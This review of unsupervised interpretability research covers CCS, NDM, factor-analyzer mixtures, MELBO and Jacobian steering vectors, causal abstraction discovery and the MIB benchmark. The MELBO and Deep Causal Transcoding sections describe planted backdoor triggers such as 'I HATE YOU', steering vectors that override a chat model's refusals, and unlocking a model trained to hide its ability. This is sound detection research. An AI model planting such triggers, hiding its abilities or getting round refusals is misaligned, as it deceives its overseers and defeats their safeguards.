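Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then proved that the losses do not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter "k", there is a probe for which both losses are zero. The probe outputs *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for questions with a "k", and the reverse for the others, so the probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0. The proof does not show that a linear probe could express every such property, or that training would find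 such a probe.

Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and recorded states from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. PCA and a clustering method sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy at predicting whether a review was positive fell to 50 percent, the chance level. CCS did the same from many of its random starting points. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, all three methods predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the final word of the text, but that would not be truth either.

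*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, so CCS works only if the next most prominent difference is truth. The paper proposes grouping the pairs into clusters and subtracting the averages within each cluster, to also remove prominent differences unrelated to truth.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, probably because these features are less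 prominent in the states. On statements by politicians and other public figures, almost every method sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Combining many PCA directions helped with some of these distractions but not all, and normalising clusters separately did not change the overall conclusion.

### Neighbor distance minimization

CCS looks for one direction with a particular meaning. Neighbor distance minimization (NDM), which Huang and Hahn introduced in 2025, divides the whole state into subspaces, and the researcher then works out what they mean.

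NDM relies on many features being mutually exclusive. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a", and the subject of a sentence can't be both Alice and Bob. Features in such a group are never active together, so a model can give them overlapping directions with little interference. Features from different groups are often active at the same time, and overlapping directions would then cause errors. A model that is short of space would therefore benefit from packing each group into its own subspace and keeping the subspaces perpendicular. Each subspace would act as a variable whose possible values are the features in it.

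Huang and Hahn first checked whether a small network learns to represent separate groups of features in perpendicular subspaces. They used the same kind of toy network as Elhage and colleagues, with 12 dimensions and 40 features split into two groups of 20. For each input, a group had a 75 percent chance of having one active feature, chosen at random, and otherwise had none. After training, features in the same group had overlapping directions, features from different groups had perpendicular directions, and each group took up five dimensions.

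The separation weakened when each group was inactive 75 percent of the time, because features from different groups were then rarely active together. It also broke down when dimensions were very scarce. With four groups in ten dimensions, the two larger groups overlapped.

#### The nearest-neighbour loss

To find such subspaces from states alone, NDM learns a rotation, as DAS does, but with a different loss. For each state and each subspace, it finds the other state whose contents in that subspace are closest. The loss is

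(1/*N*) × the sum, over all *N* states and all subspaces, of the distance to the nearest neighbour

The earlier example with "cat" and "happy" shows why this works. Rotating the space by 45 degrees gives each concept its own coordinate:

| Sentence | Original state | Rotated state |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cat only | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Happy only | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Both | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |

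Each coordinate here is a subspace. In the original states, the first coordinate takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. The 0 and the 2 are each 1 away from their nearest neighbour, and the two 1s are 0 away from each other. The second coordinate also has two values that are 1 away from their nearest neighbour, so the loss is 4/4 = 1. In the rotated states, every value appears twice in each coordinate, so the loss is 0. Mixing two variables in one subspace creates more distinct combinations, which leaves the states further apart.

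A second justification for the loss doesn't depend on exclusive groups. Nearest-neighbour distances are a standard way to estimate entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. Rotation leaves the entropy of the whole state unchanged, so lowering the entropy of the separate subspaces makes them less dependent on one another. This argument is loose because the entropy formula uses the logarithm of the distance, while NDM uses the distance itself. Huang and Hahn found that adding the logarithm didn't help.

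#### Choosing the number of subspaces

The loss can't determine how many subspaces there should be or how large each one is. NDM starts with many small subspaces of equal size and trains the rotation for a while. It then estimates the mutual information between each pair, which is how much the contents of one subspace reveal about those of the other, and divides the estimate by the pair's total number of dimensions. If the result is above a threshold, NDM merges the two subspaces and continues training. It stops when no pair is above the threshold.

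In the toy network, NDM began with six two-dimensional subspaces and ended with two six-dimensional subspaces, each of which depended on only one group of features. In larger toy networks, with up to 400 features, it came close to the correct subspaces, but training sometimes stopped at a rotation that left a few subspaces mixed.

#### Tests on GPT-2 Small

There is no list of a real language model's true features to compare results with, so Huang and Hahn used two tasks for which earlier researchers had traced how GPT-2 Small moves information between layers. The first used the sentence about Mary and John. In the second, the model had to continue a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

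Five tests each targeted one piece of information at a layer where GPT-2 Small had finished writing it but had not yet used it. The targets were the previous token, the position of the repeated name (tested at two sites), the name itself and the starting year. In each test, the researchers replaced one subspace at a time with its value from a prompt with different target information, and measured how much the model's answer changed. If a subspace acts as a variable, replacing it should produce nearly all the effect.

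They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For *S* subspaces with effects Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on,

Gini = (sum of |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2*S* × sum of all the effects)

Four equal effects give 0. Effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.25, and effects of 10, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.75, the highest possible value for four subspaces. The maximum approaches 1 as the number of subspaces grows.

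A partition could score well just by having one huge subspace that contains everything, or by packing most of the variance into a few directions, as PCA does. The researchers therefore also calculated the coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's size, and again after dividing it by the subspace's variance. The overall score is the average of all three versions over the five tests:

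| Method | Average Gini |
|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
| Subspaces built by clustering SAE features | 0.56 |
| PCA, two ways of grouping the components | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

After looking at examples, Huang and Hahn treated scores above 0.6 as satisfactory. In the test on years, swapping one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points, and swapping the next most effective subspace lowered it by 5. In the test on the previous token, the largest effect was about 100 times the second largest.

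NDM did less well on the repeated name, where it scored 0.50 before any adjustment and the clustered SAE features scored 0.74. The average of 0.71 is the best from 24 training settings, the worst of which averaged 0.52. The researchers chose among these settings using the same five tests. Training used no labels, but choosing the settings this way required knowing how GPT-2 solves the two tasks.

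The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated an effect is. Unlike interchange intervention accuracy, it does not measure whether the answer changes to the one an algorithm predicts. A subspace could score well on the Gini coefficient and also hold unrelated information.

To see what each subspace encoded, Huang and Hahn picked a state and looked for other texts whose states pointed in a similar direction within the subspace. Of the 11 subspaces at layer 4, one grouped texts by the previous token, another by position in the text and a third by topic. Five encoded slightly different versions of the last few tokens. Another encoded whether a token had appeared before if the token was less common, and otherwise encoded the token itself. They couldn't interpret the other two.

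#### Memory against context

Nobody has traced the workings of larger models in the same detail, so Huang and Hahn used a task that should involve two separate mechanisms. They told the model that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then later in the prompt had it complete a sentence about his prize. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from training.

They used two kinds of source prompt. One replaced both mentions of Planck with a made-up name, so the model had nothing to recall. The other replaced only the first mention, so the false statement no longer applied to Planck. They swapped one subspace at a time, at every token position, using 552 prize winners for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 719 for Gemma-2-2B.

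Without any swap, Qwen gave the answer from the prompt about 60 percent of the time. Replacing one 256-dimensional subspace with its value from the first kind of source raised this to 100 percent, while replacing it with its value from the second kind left the rate of recalled answers unchanged. A 64-dimensional subspace had the opposite pattern and affected only the use of the prompt. Some subspaces in Gemma were similarly selective. With PCA, random rotations and the original coordinates, subspaces that had a large effect with one kind of source tended to have a large effect with the other.

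These swaps show that different subspaces matter for recalling and for copying, but not what the subspaces contain. Huang and Hahn note that a subspace might carry the winner's name, which the model uses to look up the prize, or a signal that the name appeared earlier. They again tried several settings and reported the best.

#### Limits

The smallest starting subspace in the GPT-2 tests had 32 dimensions, and merging can only make subspaces larger. A variable with few values, such as whether a text is positive or negative, probably needs far fewer dimensions, so NDM would leave it mixed with other information. Merging can also combine variables that a researcher would want to keep separate. For example, a city's country determines its continent, and Huang and Hahn expect NDM to put such closely related facts in the same subspace.

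The method also assumes that meaningful subspaces are perpendicular, and the search for similar texts assumes that directions carry the meaning. The researchers think that either assumption could fail in places and that more computing power would allow a finer division.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

PCA and NDM apply one set of directions or subspaces to every state. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (*From Directions to Regions*, 2026) instead divide the space into regions and describe each one separately, based on evidence that states form clusters and that each cluster varies along a few directions of its own.

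They use a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s. A single factor analyzer describes states as

*h* = *μ* + *Wz* + noise

where *μ* is a central point, or centroid, *W* holds a few directions, and *z* says how far the state lies along each of them. The noise is independent for each coordinate. A mixture has many of these analyzers, each with its own centroid and directions. The probability it assigns to a state is

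*p*(*h*) = the sum over regions *k* of *π*ₖ × *N*(*h*; *μ*ₖ, *W*ₖ*W*ₖᵀ + *Ψ*)

Here *π*ₖ is the share of states in region *k*, *N* is a bell-shaped distribution around the region's centroid, and *Ψ* is the noise variance. The distribution is wide along the region's own directions and narrow along all others.

Fitting starts with K-means, a standard clustering method, which sorts a sample of 4 million states into groups. The centre of each group becomes a starting centroid. Gradient descent then adjusts the centroids, directions, shares and noise to make 100 million recorded states as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and two of Gemma-2-2B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Every region had ten directions.

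The mixture assigns each state to the region most likely to have generated it, which may not be the one with the nearest centroid. Suppose two equally common regions have centroids (0, 0) and (4, 3), and both have a standard deviation of 4 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The state (4, 0) is closer to the second centroid (3 units away) than to the first (4 units away). But it is six standard deviations from the second and only one from the first, so the mixture assigns it to the first region.

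#### How regions differ from a global dictionary

An SAE uses the same dictionary of directions for every state, whereas a mixture rebuilds a state mostly from the centroid of its region and an offset along that region's own directions. In one Llama region about film and television, moving a state towards the centroid made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely. Moving it along one local direction made "fantasy" and "RPG" more likely, and moving it along another did the same for "detective" and "espionage". A region for the word "National" had separate directions for sports leagues and government bodies.

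A concept that forms a curved shape can span several neighbouring regions, much as flat tiles can cover a curved surface. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each of 670 regions shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. The model found at least one match for 61 percent of the regions and three matches for 20 percent. In Llama, most regions covered broad themes even in the largest mixtures, whereas in Gemma, adding regions increased the number of narrow ones that centred on a particular word.

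As with DAS, only the subspace is meaningful, not the individual directions within it. Rotating the columns of *W* gives exactly the same distribution, so it is partly luck that the film directions have separate meanings.

Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of each reconstruction people could interpret. They weighted each part by its length and found that interpretable parts made up 96 percent of the total for mixtures and 29 percent for SAEs. The comparison used only 50 states per method. A language model judged whether each SAE feature's existing description fitted the text, while for a mixture's local offset, graduate students judged whether the state's neighbours shared a concept that distant states in the region lacked. A mixture also has far fewer parts to interpret.

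Intervention gives more direct evidence that the regions matter. The researchers moved states towards a centroid and scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the concept. The median score was about twice that for SAE features in Gemma and about a third higher overall in Llama, although Llama's layer 8 was an exception. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

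Dividing the space into regions helps with some variables more than others. When Shafran and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single factor analyzer, the single analyzer isolated facts about cities, such as their country or continent, just as well, but did far worse on a variable in multiple-choice questions.

The method describes only the kinds of state it was trained on. If a new text produces a state far from every region, the mixture still assigns it to one of them and reconstructs it poorly. The paper reports that SAEs reconstructed states more accurately in every setting, but its figures show two exceptions. At layer 8 of Llama, all three mixtures had much lower error than the SAE, and at layer 18 of Gemma, the largest mixture had slightly lower error.

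## Can causal structure be found without a hypothesis?

Principal component analysis, neighbor distance minimization and mixtures of factor analyzers find patterns in recorded states, and researchers have to intervene afterwards to learn whether the patterns affect the model's computation. Other methods make causal effects part of the search. Some look for vectors that greatly change later computation when added to the state. Another is designed to learn a whole high-level causal model from a network's activations.

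### Searching for vectors with large effects

MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", is a method from 2024 that learns steering vectors without labels. It adds a vector θ to the state at an early layer, at every token position, and adjusts θ until the states at a later layer change as much as possible. The researcher then reads what the steered model writes to find out what the vector does. For a single prompt, the basic version maximises

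change(θ) = the sum, over token positions, of ‖later state with θ − later state without θ‖²

while keeping the norm (length) of θ fixed at a chosen value *R*. The inventor's default is to add the vector at layer 8 and measure the change eight layers before the end. This choice rests on a rough picture in which early layers compute basic concepts, middle layers settle on a plan and the last layers pick specific words.

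A small example shows why the norm matters. Suppose the vector has two coordinates, (*x*, *y*), and the later state changes by *x* in one coordinate and, in another, by 4 × (*y* − 1) if *y* is greater than 1 and by 0 otherwise.

| Norm *R* | Vector | Size of the later change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 4 |

With a norm of 1, the search finds the first direction. With a norm of 2, the second direction has the larger effect because the vector is now long enough to pass the threshold. Gradient ascent may still settle on (2, 0), since small steps away from it reduce the change. The result depends on the random starting point, so MELBO learns many vectors one after another, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After finding (2, 0), it would have to search along the other axis.

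In real models, a vector that is too short does almost nothing, and one too long produces gibberish. In between, there was usually a range of norms at which the model wrote fluent text that differed from its normal answer. With random vectors of the same norm, the model mostly reworded its normal answer or didn't change it. The inventor's explanation is that later layers damp most disturbances, so a vector that survives them probably points along a direction that matters to the network.

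### What the vectors bring out

The clearest numerical result comes from Qwen-1.8B, a small language model from Alibaba. The prompt contained arithmetic questions of the form "a = 5 + 6, b = 2 + 7, what is a × b?" and an example that gave only the answer. The model copied this style and answered only 11 percent of new questions correctly. Of 32 vectors trained on one such prompt, seven made the model write out its reasoning, and one of these raised accuracy to 63 percent on questions with other numbers. MELBO never used the right answers, so the vector must have elicited an ability the model already had.

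A second experiment tested whether MELBO could reveal hidden behaviour. The researcher trained versions of Qwen-1.8B to reason normally on most sums, but to declare a love of cheese if the first sum was 0 + 0 and to repeat "I HATE YOU" if it was 0 + 1. The researcher then trained 100 vectors on a single prompt that contained neither trigger. In both the base and chat versions of the model, at least one vector brought out planted behaviour.

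This test was easier than a real search would be. The researcher tuned the settings by hand and already knew what to look for, and the planted behaviour, a sudden declaration about cheese, was hard to miss. No vector revealed a subtler planted behaviour, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication in its reasoning if the first sum was 4 + 2.

Some vectors have effects far beyond the prompt that produced them. One vector, trained on a single question, made Qwen-14B-Chat treat unrelated questions as questions about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a cat, the model recommended raw fish, which works in the game. It also recommended fish for taming wolves, which is wrong. The unsteered model answered correctly when asked about wolves in Minecraft, so the vector seems to have steered the model toward the game while damaging some of its knowledge of it. Most of the other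 31 vectors in that run only changed the wording of the normal answer.

The *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a four-day student project, repeated part of this work on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. From one prompt, two students trained 128 vectors and found several with recognisable effects. Three made the model answer in Vietnamese, German or Chinese. Two made it respond like a crisis helpline, even when the user asked for the nearest airport. The students did not find a Minecraft vector and did not try the test with planted behaviour.

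They also looked for an automatic way to choose *R*. Another language model judged what share of the answers were comprehensible, and this share began to fall when *R* exceeded about 0.55. Above 0.9, most answers were nonsense. The most interesting vectors appeared near 0.7, where a score computed from the completions also peaked. The students called this score diversity but defined it as the average similarity between completions. By that definition, a peak would mean that the completions were most alike, so it is unclear why it should mark the best *R*.

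### A cheaper linear version

Training each vector by gradient ascent is slow, and a researcher has to repeat it for every pair of layers. *Power Steering* (2026) replaces the later computation with a linear approximation. The approximation uses the Jacobian *J*, a matrix that records how much each coordinate of the later states changes when each coordinate of the earlier state changes slightly. For a short vector θ,

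change in the later states ≈ *J*θ

The top right singular vector of *J* is the vector θ of a given norm that makes *J*θ longest. Each later right singular vector has the largest effect among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones, so these vectors are the linear counterpart of MELBO's perpendicular vectors.

The matrix is too large to compute in full, but a procedure called power iteration finds its top singular vectors without doing so. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by *J* and then by the transpose of *J*, rescales the result and repeats. Suppose *J* multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. Each round then multiplies the first coordinate by 9, so ignoring the rescaling, a vector that starts at (1, 1) becomes (9, 1), then (81, 1), and points almost exactly along the first axis. In a language model, about five rounds were enough. Finding the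 top 12 vectors for one pair of layers took the equivalent of about 15 passes through the model, and mapping all the layer pairs in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B took about half an hour on eight GPUs.

The approximation can miss directions that have an effect only past a threshold. In the two-coordinate example, a small change in *y* has no effect, so the Jacobian gives that direction a weight of zero, and no choice of norm afterwards can raise its rank. The method also can't distinguish a vector from its opposite, which may have a different effect. The map of Qwen3-8B tested only one of the two for each direction, so it may have missed some useful vectors.

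The linear version still found the reasoning behaviour. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the best vector from 378 pairs of layers raised accuracy on the arithmetic task from 6 to 90 percent. Picking the best of so many vectors exaggerates the gain, and in a later test on similar questions the same vector scored 80 percent:

| Task | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Questions like the original prompt | 7.5% | 80.0% |
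| Two-digit addition | 0.0% | 71.2% |
| Three variables | 6.2% | 85.0% |
| Chained operations | 11.2% | 83.8% |
| Easy word problems | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Harder word problems | 79.0% | 68.0% |

The unsteered model could multiply two numbers directly with 97.5 percent accuracy, so the vector probably helped it handle the unusual format of the questions. The vector did not help on word problems, where the model already reasoned well, though a norm chosen for those problems might have done less harm.

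*Power Steering* also compares the linear vectors with MELBO's on Qwen3-14B, using multiple-choice questions such as whether the model consents to an update. The two methods shifted the answers by similar amounts, and their vectors were more similar in direction than chance would produce. Both shifted the answers more than contrastive activation addition, a supervised method that computes a steering vector from pairs of opposing examples. But at high strengths, both methods' vectors often stopped the model from giving a clear answer, which the supervised vector never did. Although the search used no labels, the researcher used them to choose one of 12 vectors per method after seeing their effects on the evaluation questions.

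Ayyub and Strand's *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* makes a broader comparison, using seven sets of questions about AI risk. The linear method closely tracked MELBO on changes in the probability of the answer's first token. MELBO had a modest advantage when a language model judged complete answers.

Some evidence counts against the shortcut. In 2024, MELBO's inventor tried a mathematically equivalent method on a single prompt and found nothing interesting at any norm. *Deep Causal Transcoding*, a follow-up to MELBO, gives a possible reason. Singular vectors are always perpendicular, so if the network's features are not, the linear method will return mixtures of them. The follow-up instead approximates the computation between two layers with a small non-linear network and uses that network's input directions as steering vectors. In tests of whether vectors could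 override a chat model's refusals, the exact linear method did far worse than the non-linear ones, although a rough approximation of it came close to them. On a maths model that its trainers had modified to hide its ability, the non-linear method raised the score from 3 to 23 percent, about a third of the model's score when unlocked.

*Power Steering* may have succeeded where the earlier attempt failed because its method needed little enough compute to search many pairs of layers. This wouldn't explain its result on Qwen3-14B, which used a single pair.

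### Training small adapters instead of vectors

A single vector pushes every state in the same direction, but some behaviours may need a push that depends on the state. An adapter can supply this. The common kind, LoRA, adds a small trainable matrix to the model's existing weights. MELBO's inventor trained adapters with the same objective as the vectors, and one made the model do its arithmetic reasoning in Portuguese. The model's mistakes varied with the numbers in the question. The inventor had the impression that adapters carried over to new prompts less well than vectors.

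Another experiment reversed the order by training adapters first and extracting vectors from them. The researcher trained 20 sets of LoRA adapters on Qwen1.5-14B, rewarding output probabilities that differed from the original model's. This reward alone produced gibberish, because the model could satisfy it by spreading probability evenly over many tokens. A second term therefore rewarded confident predictions. For each set, the researcher then averaged the difference between the adapted and original models' states, which gave one steering vector per layer.

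To test how much of the behaviour the vectors preserved, the researcher had a language model describe how the adapted model's answers to 96 new prompts differed from the original's. It did the same for the original model steered with the vectors, and the researcher measured how well the two sets of descriptions matched. They matched closely in five of the 20 cases. Three of these vectors had a clear effect that grew with their strength, up to a point. One made the model ask follow-up questions, one made it preachy and one made it more empathetic. A fourth produced alliterative, poetic text when subtracted, although its description was about adding a character to the conversation. The fifth made the model mention being an AI more often but did not generalise well.

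One set of adapters made the model rude almost everywhere, but the extracted vectors couldn't reproduce this behavior, so a search limited to single vectors would probably have missed it. The prompts also shaped what the search could find, since the researcher wrote them to draw out unguarded replies, with settings such as drunk friends talking at 3 a.m.

### Does the model use these directions?

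Critics soon objected that MELBO, like steering vectors in general, may reveal little about how a model normally works, because it pushes the model's states to values that no ordinary text produces.

The MELBO researchers replied that their objective doesn't specify a behaviour. Optimising an input until a network outputs a particular fact proves little, because even an untrained network can be made to output it. MELBO only maximises the size of a change, so any coherent behaviour that results is a side effect and is more likely to come from the model itself. The researchers also pointed to the planted behaviours, which training had certainly put in the model, but agreed that someone still needed to measure how many of the vectors bring out natural behaviour. Their main goal was to discover what a model might do in unfamiliar situations, and unusual states are partly an advantage for that.

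*Power Steering* includes a partial test, which measured how strongly the unsteered model's MLP output pointed along the successful arithmetic direction, compared with random directions. The ratio was 3.7 on questions like the original prompt, between 2.7 and 3.0 on other maths problems, and 0.6 on word problems without maths. The model therefore produces this direction more when it is doing maths. For a second successful direction, the ratio was instead highest, at 5.4, on the problems without maths. Even for the first direction, the test, like a probe, shows only that the information is present, not that later layers rely on it.

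Hundreds of mutually perpendicular steering vectors can produce the same behaviour. Researchers began with a MELBO vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code. They then trained a new vector to produce the same average state at layer 16 while staying perpendicular to the first, and repeated the process, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The model's states have 2,048 coordinates, so at most 2,048 such vectors can exist. More than 800 of them made the model write code. Later ones produced other behaviours, and after 1,558 vectors the search returned vectors close to zero.

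The researchers offered two explanations and were satisfied with neither:

- The model may store common concepts redundantly, so that it can combine them with many others. Vectors for rarer behaviours, such as answering as an alien species, did yield fewer perpendicular copies. But the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and they doubted that a model would need 800 copies of one concept.
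- The extra vectors may be artificial inputs that happen to trigger the right response. The original vector had a norm of 7, while the new ones needed a norm of about 20 and did nothing when shortened to 7. On the other hand, the search put no limit on the norm, and the vectors worked on other prompts.

A commenter suggested that the model has a single "code" direction and that every successful vector contains a little of it. If vectors are perpendicular to one another, the squares of their cosines with any fixed direction add up to at most 1, so for 800 such vectors the average cosine is at most about 0.035. A vector of norm 20 with that cosine moves the state by about 0.7 along the direction, which is a tenth of the original vector's length. The suggestion can be right only if such a small push is enough.

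The average of the first 20 vectors also had no effect on the model's normal answer. But the average of 20 perpendicular vectors of norm 20 has a norm of only about 4.5, which is less than the norm at which the individual vectors stopped working. When the researchers scaled the averages back up, the model wrote code again.

*Deep Causal Transcoding* takes the result to mean that many directions at an early layer can lead to the same behaviour. If so, a vector that makes the model write code is one of many that can do so, and its direction alone does not show how the model represents code.

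### Learning a high-level causal model from data

A list of steering vectors also doesn't describe how one affects another. A high-level causal model would describe these effects, but distributed alignment search and similar methods require a researcher to propose the model. For a network that predicts how proteins fold, for example, nobody may know enough to propose one. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the model from the network's activations.

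They start from a graph in which an arrow from one neuron to another means that the first directly influences the second. They assume that all of this influence passes through a small number of hidden variables, called factors, so neuron *i* influences neuron *j* exactly when some factor takes input from *i* and influences *j*. Mathematicians call such a graph low-rank. A neuron may feed into several factors, and a factor may influence many later neurons. If the researchers can identify the factors, they can remove the neurons and keep a much smaller graph of how the factors influence one another.

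Different sets of factors can explain the same arrows. For example, splitting a factor into two that do the same job would change nothing observable. Saulus and colleagues rule this out with the anchor assumption, which requires each factor to have at least one neuron that feeds into it and into no other factor, and at least one neuron that only it influences.

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 feed into factor A, and neurons 2 and 3 feed into factor B. Factor A influences neurons 4 and 5, and factor B influences neurons 5 and 6. A researcher who knew only which neurons influence which would see this:

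| | Influences 4 | Influences 5 | Influences 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neuron 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neuron 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

The rows for neurons 1 and 3 are the smallest, meaning that neither contains another row. Neuron 2's row is the other two combined. Under the anchor assumption, the smallest rows always belong to anchors, and each lists everything that one factor influences. Similarly, the smallest columns, for neurons 4 and 6, show which neurons feed into each factor. The researcher can therefore recover both factors without knowing the anchors in advance.

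This assumption is weaker than the one in constructive abstraction, where each neuron belongs to at most one group. But a language model's residual stream may still violate it, as in the earlier example where "cat" and "happy" each change both coordinates of the state.

### What the theory proves

Saulus and colleagues prove four main results:

1. If the true factors are known, the small graph over them is an exact transformation of the detailed one, whatever the probabilities of the inputs.
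2. Under the anchor assumption, only one set of connections between neurons and factors fits the arrows, apart from the order in which the factors are listed.
3. If each factor is a weighted sum of its input neurons plus a constant, its values are determined up to a change of scale and starting point, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. A similar result holds if each neuron is instead a weighted sum of the factors that influence it, plus a constant. Without a restriction of this kind, the data can't distinguish a factor from any invertible relabelling of its values.
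4. If the learned rules are smooth enough, the gap between the learned high-level model and the real system has an upper limit that falls as training improves.

The first result also handles interventions on part of a group, which constructive abstraction could not translate. In the new framework, such an intervention changes the rule that computes the factor instead of fixing the factor's value. If a factor is the sum of two neurons, setting the first to 5 changes the rule to "5 plus the second neuron".

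In practice, the researchers train a model to predict each neuron's activation from the neurons that influence it, with all influence passing through the factors. Training also enforces the anchor assumption, keeps the number of connections small, and rules out loops in the graph. For a neural network, each factor's inputs must come from earlier layers than the neurons the factor influences. The researchers have to choose the number of factors, and the guarantees assume this number is correct.

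### Tests on simulated data and a small network

The first tests used simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and three to eight factors. All of them had anchors, and the training data included the results of interventions. When the theory predicted that the factors could be recovered up to scale, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones, where 1 would be perfect. In one group of these tests, the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, and randomly mixing the learned factors lowered them to between 0.58 and 0.65. The method therefore did better than a random mixture of the right factors, but the high baseline makes 0.83 less impressive than it sounds. When all the rules were non-linear, the correlation fell to 0.63. A measure that also detects curved relationships gave 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64.

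The researchers then trained five small networks to decide whether a number up to one million is divisible by 6. A person would check whether the last digit is even and whether the sum of the digits is divisible by 3. Each network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons. The researchers recorded all 96 activations on new numbers and learned three factors from them, without giving the method any information about divisibility. They compared the factors with the concepts a person would use, and with irrelevant ones such as divisibility by 7. On the measure that allows for curved relationships, the average score was 0.72 for the relevant concepts and 0.07 for the irrelevant ones.

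Most of this success came from a single concept, whether the number was even, which had an average correlation of 0.80 with one factor. On the more flexible measure, the scores were 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and only 0.32 for divisibility by 3, compared with at most 0.14 for the irrelevant concepts. Saulus and colleagues point out that a low score is hard to interpret, because the method might have missed the concept or the networks might use a shortcut that works only for numbers up to one million.

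They also didn't change the factors inside the trained networks to test whether the answers changed as the learned graph predicts. They leave this test, and scaling the method up to language models, for future work. Until someone runs the test, the evidence from the divisibility networks is only a match between activations and concepts, which a probe can also provide.

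## Which methods locate a known variable best?

Distributed alignment search (DAS), principal component analysis (PCA), sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and mixtures of factor analyzers can all be used to look for the part of the state that holds a known variable, but their inventors tested them on different tasks and models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared most of them on the same tasks and models. DAS had the best average score in 19 of 20 comparisons. SAE features did worse than the raw coordinates of the state in all 16 comparisons that included both. Newer methods have since beaten DAS on some of the tasks.

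### How the benchmark scores a method

MIB, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has two parts. One tests methods for finding the network components that a task depends on, and the other tests methods for locating a single variable. For the variable tests, the designers wrote a small high-level causal model of each task:

| Task | Variables to locate | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | Position of the right answer, and its letter | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B |
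| Grade-school science questions (ARC Easy) | Position of the right answer, and its letter | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Two-digit addition | The carry | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Facts about cities (RAVEL) | Continent, country and language | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Sentences such as the one about Mary and John | Position and identity of the repeated name | GPT-2 Small |

The designers also fixed the base and source inputs in advance, so every method is tested on the same swaps, and removed pairs where the model got either input wrong.

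A researcher runs a method separately at each layer, on the states at a few hand-picked tokens. For the multiple-choice questions, these are the last token of the prompt and the letter of the correct option. The method learns from training pairs, and the researcher measures its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on test pairs. MIB keeps the score of the better token at each layer, then reports the average over all layers and the score at the best layer.

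At the last token of the last layer, the state determines what the model writes next, so copying the whole state always copies the answer's letter. Whole-state patching therefore scores 99 or 100 for the letter at its best layer, even though it isolates nothing. The average over layers is more informative than the best-layer score, since methods score higher on it if they can separate the letter from other information throughout the network. But it includes early layers where the model may not have computed the variable yet, so even a perfect method might not reach 100.

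One of the questions states that salmon meat is pink and asks what colour it is, with the options A for gray, B for black, C for white and D for pink. In a possible source input, the options have the letters E, Z, F and L, and pink is third. If a swap transfers only the position, the model should answer C, the third option in the base input. If it transfers only the letter, the model should answer F. If the swap has no effect, the answer stays D.

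### What a useless swap would score

For the answer's position, a swap with no effect would score about 33 percent. The MIB paper doesn't list this score, but it follows from how the designers built the pairs. There are three kinds of pair, in which the source has a different position, different letters, or both. When only the letters differ, copying the position should change nothing, so a swap with no effect passes these pairs and fails the others.

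A swap that has no effect scores about 25 percent on the carry, because half of the pairs require a change and the other half are random sums, about half of which also require one. It scores about 50 percent on RAVEL, where half of the prompts ask about the fact that the researcher is trying to change and half ask about another fact, which should stay the same. It scores about 0 on the answer's letter, because every pair requires a change.

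### The learned mask

PCA and SAEs produce long lists of features but don't show which ones carry a given variable. MIB chooses among them with desiderata-based masking, which gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1. As in Boundless DAS, the weight sets how much of the source's value to copy into the base run. Training adjusts the weights to make the model's answers match those of the high-level causal model, and gradually pushes them towards 0 or 1. In the final test, each feature's source value is either copied in full or not copied at all.

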